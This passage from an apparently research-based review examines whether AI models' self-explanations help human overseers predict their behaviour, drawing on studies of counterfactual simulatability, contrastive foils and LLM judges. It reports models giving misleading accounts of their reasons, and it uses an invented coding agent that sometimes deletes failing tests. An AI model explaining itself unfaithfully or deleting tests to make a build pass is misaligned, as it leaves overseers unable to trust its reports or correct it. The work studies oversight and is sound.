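Explanations from all 18 models helped, by between 3.8 and 10.8 points. Since accuracy was already fairly high without explanations, Mayne and colleagues also report the gain as a share of the largest gain possible:

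normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 80 to 86 per cent, for example, it adds 6 of a possible 20 points, a normalised gain of 30 per cent. Gains for the 18 models ranged from 11 to 37 per cent. The same formula gives about 5 per cent for Hong and Roth's human participants, although they were predicting an older model on a different task.

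A model's explanation of itself also helped more than an explanation by a different model that had given the same answer. The difference was consistent but small, between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points of normalised gain, and the other model's explanations provided roughly 90 per cent as much benefit. Much of the benefit to predictors therefore seems to come from sensible reasoning about the case, which another model can supply, rather than from anything only the model could report about itself.

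About 6 to 15 per cent of explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the changed case wrong. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It continued straight and explained that it preferred not to take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. An overseer who believed the explanation would have expected it to continue straight again.

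#### Surprising behaviour

Explanations are less helpful for predicting behaviour that surprises people. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, looked for unexpected behaviour in models' responses to real users' prompts, then edited the prompts to find out what caused it. In one case, Gemma-3-27B was explaining a program with a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, it misstated the range of numbers the function returns. After the researchers renamed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in 1 of 30 responses.

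Five language models then predicted whether particular edits would change a behaviour, with no human predictors for comparison. Each read the conversation, either alone or with an explanation from the model that had produced the behaviour. Ordinary self-explanations did not improve the predictions. The researchers also trained models to give explanations based on the results of such experiments. These explanations helped weak predictors but made strong ones worse, because they were specific, confident and often wrong.

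Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their results differ from Mayne and colleagues' because the tasks differ, which seems plausible. Both models whose explanations failed to help were from the Qwen family, but Mayne and colleagues found gains even for very small Qwen models, so limited capability is unlikely to be the whole reason. If the task explains the difference, the task behind the negative result is probably closer to an overseer's situation, since people tend to ask why when something surprises them. The positive result may be a better guide to how explanations work for routine decisions.

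#### Different forms of explanation

The form of an explanation also matters. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), three small models answered questions about a passage, and another language model predicted their answers to a different question about the same passage. This study also had no human participants.

| Explanation | Gain in exactly correct predictions (points) |
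|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | 18 to 24 |
| The sentence that most influenced the answer | 10 to 17 |
| A justification written after the answer | 3 to 4 |
| The single word that most influenced the answer | −1 to 1 |

Going by this study's results, overseers who ask for a justification after the answer would get the less useful kind of self-explanation. However, Chen and colleagues found no clear difference between reasoning written before the answer and a justification written after it. Some of the benefit of step-by-step reasoning also came from the information it gave about the passage. One model's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24 points, but it also improved predictions of the other models' answers by 18 points on average.

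#### Training for better predictions

Developers could train models to write reasoning that makes them easier to predict. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) rewarded a model when a second language model could use its written reasoning to predict its answers to altered versions of a question. They did not use people as predictors either.

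In one version, the researchers planted a hint in the question, such as a professor's supposed opinion, then removed it from the changed question. Training improved predictions by about 35 points on a measure that counts both missed influences and false alarms. The trained models often wrote that they were following the hint. In another version, a language model wrote more varied changes, such as asking for the most likely option instead of the least likely. The gain was only about 2 points, and on two of the four datasets it came from the models' answers becoming more predictable rather than from better reasoning text.

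Hase and Potts saw no transfer between planted hints and the more varied changes. Training on hints that favoured an answer raised the score from 34 to 72 per cent on hints of that kind, but only from 53 to 57 per cent on hints that counted against an answer.

### Who picks the changed inputs?

In all these studies of counterfactual simulation, the researchers decided how the inputs would change. This limits what a good score can tell an overseer:

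1. A simulatability score is an average over the changed inputs that the researchers chose.
2. An explanation can help with some changed inputs and not with others.
3. An overseer who asks why the model did P rather than Q mainly needs help with the changes that would make the difference between P and Q.
4. The researchers chose the changes without finding out which Q overseers had in mind.

Conclusion: a good score does not show that an explanation answers the overseer's question.

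The first premise is true by definition. Hong and Roth's human results support the second weakly, because the gains were small, and Hase and Potts's results support it more strongly. The third follows from the link described earlier between a foil and the change in input that would produce it. The fourth describes the studies, whose changed inputs came from algorithms, existing records, fixed rules for editing questions, or language models.

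An invented example based on the pinned library shows how large the gap could be. Suppose the agent explains that it pinned the library to keep the test suite intact. Researchers test the explanation on ten changed versions of the task. Eight change something about the test, such as marking it obsolete, and two change the agent's permissions. Without the explanation, an overseer predicts the agent's behaviour correctly half the time. With it, the overseer is right 90 per cent of the time when the test changes but still 50 per cent when the permissions do. Average accuracy rises from 50 to 82 per cent, but the explanation has not helped an overseer who wants to know why the agent didn't rewrite the calling code.

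We can write the overall gain as

gain = Σ w(x′) g(x′)

where g(x′) is the gain on a changed input x′ and w(x′) is how much weight that input has in the test. An overseer's foil implies a different set of weights from the researchers'. This makes no difference if the explanation helps equally with every change, but it can make a large difference if it doesn't.

Much of the existing evidence, including Hong and Roth's human study and Mayne and colleagues' positive results, also comes from two-way decisions, where the foil is obvious. Neither shows whether explanations help when the overseer could have any of several foils in mind, as when supervising a coding agent.

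Mayne and colleagues say that the validity of a test "hinges on" the choice of inputs, and Chen and colleagues write that users and developers should decide which changed inputs they care about.

#### Would a broader set of inputs solve the problem?

One could reply that researchers don't need to know each overseer's foil, because a broad enough set of changed inputs would cover most foils. If an explanation helped people predict how a model would respond to changes in permissions, tests, deadlines and instructions, it would probably help most overseers, whatever their foil.

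This is a good reason to use varied inputs, but it doesn't justify relying on the average. The set in the example was broad enough to include changes in permissions, and the average still hid the explanation's failure on them. To detect such failures, researchers would have to report the gain for each type of change, as Hong and Roth do, and check that none is close to zero.

Mayne and colleagues keep their changes to the input small because, they warn, if a changed input is too different from the original, predicting the output tests what the predictor knows about the model's general knowledge rather than testing the explanation. But an overseer's foil might require a large change, such as replacing the instruction "get the build passing" with "bring the project up to date".

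Some foils may also be impossible to produce by editing the task, because the model's training rules them out. An explanation that correctly cites training as the reason would get little credit on a test that only changes inputs.

### A test with overseers' own foils

Doshi-Velez and Kim's original proposal for counterfactual simulation gave people more control. They suggested asking people to edit the input themselves in order to change the model's output. Hase and Bansal had people predict the effects of ready-made edits instead, because this was easier to do on a large scale. Letting people choose the edit does not by itself reveal their foil, since the researchers could still specify the output that the edit should produce. But we could ask people for the foil first:

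1. Show overseers a task and what the agent did, and collect their foils as in the proposed measurement of foil mismatch.
2. For each foil, run the agent on edited versions of the task to find changes that make the foil much more common, along with similar changes that don't.
3. Have each overseer predict the effects of changes based on their own foil, of changes based on another overseer's foil, and of changes chosen as in existing studies.
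4. Show a random half of the overseers the agent's explanation, and have everyone predict again.
5. Compare how much the two halves improve on each set of changes.

An agent can act differently each time it does the same task, so overseers should predict whether a change makes an action much more common, rather than what happens in a single run. Karvonen and colleagues similarly asked whether an edit would change how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. In the earlier invented example, the agent never rewrote the calling code without permission, but rewrote it in 35 of 100 runs when it had permission. An overseer whose foil was the rewrite should therefore predict that permission would make the rewrite much more common.

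The overseers who never see an explanation show how much people improve just by making the predictions twice. Comparing the sets of changes then tests the argument directly. If explanations help as much with overseers' own foils as with the standard changes, existing scores are a reasonable guide and who picks the inputs matters little in practice. If they help much less, existing scores are too optimistic. Changes based on other people's foils would help separate the effect of an overseer having a particular foil in mind from the effect of using foils at all.

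Even without an explanation, the effects of some sets of changes may be easier to predict than those of others. This would leave less room for improvement, so researchers should report the normalised gain as well. They should also report how often they could find no change that produced an overseer's foil. Omitting those cases without saying so would make the test look more complete than it was.

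Overseers should give their confidence as a percentage, which Hong and Roth's 1-to-5 scale did not allow. If an explanation raised overseers' confidence from 60 to 85 per cent but their accuracy only from 61 to 63 per cent, they would go from well calibrated to badly overconfident. The explanation could then make oversight worse despite the gain in accuracy, because overseers who feel sure of what the agent will do have less reason to check.

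The test would have to be large to detect gains as small as the one Hong and Roth found. Suppose that a fifth of predictions change from wrong to right or from right to wrong between the two phases. Detecting a 2-point improvement within one group would then take about 3,900 pairs of predictions, at the usual 5 per cent significance and 80 per cent power. Comparing the two halves would take several times as many. Detecting a 10-point improvement, which would matter much more to an overseer, would take only about one twenty-fifth as many pairs as detecting a 2-point one.

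## Stating the foil: what helps and what it costs

If overseers go wrong partly because they leave their foils unstated, an obvious remedy is to make the foil explicit. The overseer could name it, or the system could try to infer it. The system could also show what else the model might have done, or the task could present two options side by side. The overseer of the pinned library would learn something different from each method, but could still miss something important.

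### When the overseer names the foil

Researchers in automated planning have a fairly precise method for answering someone who thinks a different plan would have been better. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, call theirs *model reconciliation*. The robot and the person each have a model of the task, which includes the possible actions and the requirements and cost of each. The robot's plan has the lowest total cost in its own model but may look wasteful or impossible in the person's. To explain the plan, the system corrects the person's model until no other plan has a lower cost in it.

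Their example is Fetch, a mobile robot that can topple over if it moves without tucking in its arm and lowering its torso. To carry a block across a room, it picks up the block, tucks in its arm, moves, and puts the block down. Someone who doesn't know about the toppling will wonder why it tucks in its arm. One correction is enough to explain this: Fetch has to tuck in its arm before it can move.

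Let M be the person's model, E the corrections, and C(π, M + E) the cost of plan π once the person has accepted them. If we count a plan that can't work as infinitely expensive, a complete explanation must satisfy

C(π, M + E) ≤ C(π′, M + E) for every alternative plan π′

The system looks for the smallest E that does this. Because the person hasn't named a foil, the explanation has to cover every plan they might have in mind. If they name one or more foils, the inequality needs to hold only for those, so the explanation can be shorter, although the person may later name another.

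The shortest explanation can also stop being convincing when the person learns more about the robot. Suppose they later learn that Fetch must lower its torso before moving, but don't know that tucking in the arm also lowers the torso. The plan now seems to be missing a step. Sreedharan and colleagues therefore also describe a kind of explanation that stays convincing whatever else the person learns about the robot's model. Here it would state from the start that Fetch can move only with its torso lowered and that tucking in the arm lowers the torso.

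In the pinned-library case, the overseer wrongly believes that the agent could edit the calling code. Correcting that belief rules out the rewrite, and the pin then looks like the best option left, since the overseer already thinks deleting the test is worse. But if the overseer later learns that the agent could have asked for permission, the pin will look wrong again. To prevent this, the explanation might add that nobody could have answered until morning. If somebody could have answered within minutes, there may be no truthful correction that makes the pin look best, and the overseer would then have found a real fault in what the agent did.

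In one study that Sreedharan and colleagues describe, participants judged whether a simulated robot's route was valid and as short as possible. They could ask for explanations that corrected their map of the building, and most judged correctly. In another study, participants explained plans themselves. When the researchers told them to reveal as little as possible, most gave the smallest complete explanation.

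These methods are hard to apply to a coding agent, because a language model has no explicit list of actions and their costs to compare with the overseer's. If the overseer asks why the agent didn't rewrite the code, the answer is the agent's own account of its behavior and may be false. The overseer can check a claim about permissions by looking at the settings, but has no similar way to check a claim about the agent's preferences.

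Naming a foil also narrows what people look for. Someone who asks why Alex, rather than somebody else, ate the cake will look for differences between people and ignore differences between foods. In *The surprising consequences of engaging in contrastive explanation*, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo (2020) studied 340 adults who needed to find several kinds of patterns to best predict an outcome. Committing to one contrast made people less likely to discover the other patterns. Similarly, an overseer who reads dozens of runs asking "why pin rather than rewrite?" will probably notice the missing permission, but might not notice that the agent tends to delete slow tests.

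### When the system guesses the foil

Overseers often won't state their foil, so the system may have to infer it. *Explanations, expectations and empirical studies* (Riveiro, 2024) lists a project that uses eye-tracking to predict people's foils. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) took a simpler approach and predicted what most people would answer.

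Their participants chose which of seven exercises was best for each fictional character. One character, Natalie, was 62 and retired, did little exercise, liked indoor group activities and wanted to build muscle and become more flexible. In one version of the task, participants read that many people would choose resistance training for Natalie but the AI suggested pilates. The explanation they read was that resistance training might build more muscle, but pilates would do more for her flexibility.

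To predict the foil, the researchers first had 20 people choose exercises for five characters each, without any help. Each choice implied that the person preferred one exercise to the six others, which gave 600 comparisons in all. The researchers used these to fit a scoring rule:

score(x, y) = w · g(x, y)

x is the character, y is the exercise, and g measures how well the exercise suits the character's fitness, goals and preferences. The weights w represent how much each of these matters to people. The researchers fitted a second set of weights to an exercise expert's choices. The foil was the exercise, other than the AI's suggestion, that scored highest under w. GPT-4 then wrote an explanation that covered only how the AI's suggestion was better than the foil according to the expert's weights, apart from briefly acknowledging any ways it was worse.

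The rule only roughly predicted any one person's choices. It got 69 per cent of comparisons right for people it had not been fitted to, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

The main experiment had 628 participants, all adults in the United States. They answered five questions alone, then 14 with whatever help their group received, then five more alone. The researchers simulated the AI so that it gave wrong advice on 4 of the 14.

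| Group | Score on the last five questions | How often people followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 32% | – |
| Ordinary explanation of the AI's suggestion | 39% | 58% |
| Contrast with the predicted foil | 47% | 58% |
| Contrast with a random foil | 41% | 54% |
| Contrast with the participant's own answer | 43% | 59% |

The scores in the table are adjusted for how well people did on the first five questions. People who saw the predicted foil learned more than those who saw an ordinary explanation (p = .02), and were about as accurate while the AI was helping them (56 and 58 per cent). Their advantage over people who saw a random foil was less certain (p = .09), so some of the benefit may come from seeing any contrast at all. Buçinca and colleagues point out that even a random exercise was a fairly sensible choice in this task. A random foil might do much worse in other tasks.

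The gain also varied between people. Among those who saw the predicted foil, high scorers on a test of open-minded thinking got 52 per cent of the last questions right, and low scorers got 42 per cent.

None of the contrasts helped people spot bad advice. When the AI was wrong, people with its help chose correctly 14 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for people without it. The design made bad advice hard to spot because the foil was also wrong on those questions, so the explanation gave reasons for preferring one wrong answer to another. An overseer faces the same danger, since a good answer to "why pin rather than delete?" doesn't show that the agent should have pinned the library.

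The experiment measured how well people chose exercises a few minutes later, not how well they understood the AI. It shows that a predicted foil can help people learn a task, but it doesn't show that one would help them oversee an agent.

#### Asking for the foil first

The group that answered before seeing the AI's suggestion learned no more than the group whose foil the system predicted, even though the system had their exact foil. The group that answered first also felt less competent, less free to choose and less connected to the AI, although they didn't report more mental effort.

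Earlier studies had found that people follow less bad advice if they commit to an answer before they see it. In this experiment, participants who committed first followed as much bad advice as everyone else. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that participants were particularly persuaded by an explanation of why their own answer was worse. An overseer who writes "it should have rewritten the code" and then reads a fluent case against rewriting might drop a good objection in the same way.

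#### What the predicted foil leaves out

Buçinca and colleagues also found that the predicted foil was the AI's second choice in about 63 per cent of cases, compared with about 17 per cent if the foil were picked at random from the six remaining exercises. In the other 37 per cent, an explanation aimed at the likely human answer would have left out the AI's strongest alternative. This comes close to measuring foil mismatch, but the foils came from a model of the average person, and the "AI" was a scoring rule with seven options.

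For the pinned library, a system that predicted the most popular foil would explain why the agent hadn't rewritten the code. In the invented survey, that would answer 22 of the 36 overseers who had a foil, but none of them would learn that the agent often deletes the test. The system might also guess wrong, since the language models that Besch and Gerstenberg tested often chose different foils than people did.

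### Do people want a contrast?

Identifying the foil may not be enough to determine what an explanation should say about it. Riveiro and Thill (2021), in *'That's (not) the output I expected!'*, showed 181 people the outputs of a program that sorts texts into categories. Some explanations said why the program had chosen a category, and others said why it had chosen that category instead of another. The first kind suited outputs that people had anticipated, as the researchers expected. They also expected the second kind to suit surprising outputs, but neither kind seemed to, although the contrasts contained some of what people needed.

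In a follow-up study, *The challenges of providing explanations of AI systems*, Riveiro and Thill (2022) asked people what explanation they would like. When the output was what they expected, most people didn't want one. When it wasn't, people who picked from a list disagreed on which explanation they wanted, while people who answered in their own words slightly favoured an explanation of how the system worked internally. So people's expectations can indicate when a system should explain itself, but not necessarily how. Riveiro speculates that people may need to learn how a system works before contrasts become useful. For example, an overseer who has never used a coding agent might first need to know that its permissions vary from project to project.

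People don't always prefer contrasts either. Ahn, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, asked 698 people in the United States to rank six explanations of an AI system's decision, such as a medical diagnosis or a film recommendation. Overall, participants ranked a complete list of the factors highest for usefulness, trust and helping them understand the decision, although they found it harder to pick out what mattered in it.

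The exception was participants who read about a refused loan. They preferred to hear what would have got them the loan, or how they differed from someone who had been successful. The foil is most obvious in this case, so the result fits the idea that a contrast works best when it matches the question people are asking. But Ahn and colleagues compared the person with other people, or with their own past or hypothetical self, and didn't ask participants which comparison they had in mind. They also measured what people liked, not what helped them predict the system's decisions.

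### Showing what else the model might have done

A system could show the model's alternatives instead of guessing what the overseer has in mind. It could run the agent on the same task 100 times and report that the agent pinned the library in 70 runs and deleted the test in 30. The overseer would see that deletion was a real possibility and that rewriting was not. They wouldn't see why the agent never rewrote the code, and nothing would remind them that the agent could have asked for permission, because it never did.

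The closest evidence on displays like this comes from systems that give people two answers. Buçinca and colleagues cite two studies in which people who saw a model's top two predictions or got a second opinion relied less on bad advice in some situations. Their own contrasts also showed people two options but had no such effect, perhaps because both options were wrong whenever the AI was.

They did find that displaying a foil made participants more likely to pick it when they rejected the AI's suggestion. Participants picked random foils about as often as predicted ones. A display that lists deletion among the agent's usual actions might therefore make deleting tests seem more acceptable, or make overseers too quick to approve the pin.

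The system could reduce these risks by asking overseers for their foil before showing them the runs, and adding the foil to the list. An overseer who had written "rewrite the calling code" would see that this happened in 0 of 100 runs. That should prompt them to find out why, and they would find the answer in the permission settings. They would also learn about deletion, which they hadn't thought to ask about.

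This approach has the drawbacks of both methods. The overseer has to answer a question first, which Buçinca and colleagues' participants seem to have disliked, and somebody has to pay for 100 runs. It would make sense to reserve this approach for actions that are surprising or hard to undo.

### When the task supplies the foil

When an evaluator compares two outputs instead of rating one, the evaluator doesn't have to come up with a foil, and the learning system doesn't have to infer the foil behind a thumbs-down. If the overseer sees the pin next to the deletion and chooses the pin, the system can't infer that they preferred the deletion.

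But how useful the comparison is depends on which actions the pair contains. Suppose each pair comes from two runs of the agent. In 49 per cent of pairs (0.7²), both runs will pin the library, and in 9 per cent (0.3²), both will delete the test. In those 58 per cent, the overseer has to choose between two runs that did much the same thing. Only the remaining 42 per cent compare a pin with a deletion. No pair includes a rewrite, so an overseer who wanted one can't say so.

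Forced choices like these can be close to arbitrary, at least when the evaluators are language models. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini rated pairs of answers on a 10-point scale. The average ratings of the two sides differed by 0.19 and 0.36 points, and neither difference was statistically significant. The same models also had to choose a winner from each pair. On many questions where the ratings were almost equal, the winner often changed when the researchers repeated the comparison.

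The order of the options matters too. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) had models decide which of two texts was more relevant to a search. Swapping the order reversed about 24 to 45 per cent of the verdicts, depending on the model. In around three quarters of these reversals, the model was more than 95 per cent confident in both verdicts.

Comparisons may also be easier to sway than separate ratings. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), models making comparisons favoured assertive, long-winded or flattering answers, even though they were told to judge only how well each answer followed its instructions. They were also reluctant to call a tie between equally good answers. Models giving separate ratings were less swayed by these traits and more often gave equal answers the same score. If this holds for coding tasks, a run that confidently calls the pin "the standard fix" might beat one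 that admits it is a stopgap.

Ratings can be inconsistent. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), language models rated each response ten times. At least a fifth of the ratings differed from the model's most common rating for that response, and the scores bunched near the top of the scale. A rating also leaves the foil unstated. One overseer might give the pin a 5 because they were thinking of a rewrite, while another gives it an 8 because they were thinking of deletion, and no one could tell from the numbers why they disagreed.

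All four studies used language models as evaluators, and people may be more consistent or make different errors. But the problem of the missing rewrite arises whoever is judging. Evaluators should be able to declare a tie, or to reject both options and write down what they wanted instead. If many write "rewrite the calling code", developers will know to check what the agent was allowed to do before trying to change what it prefers.
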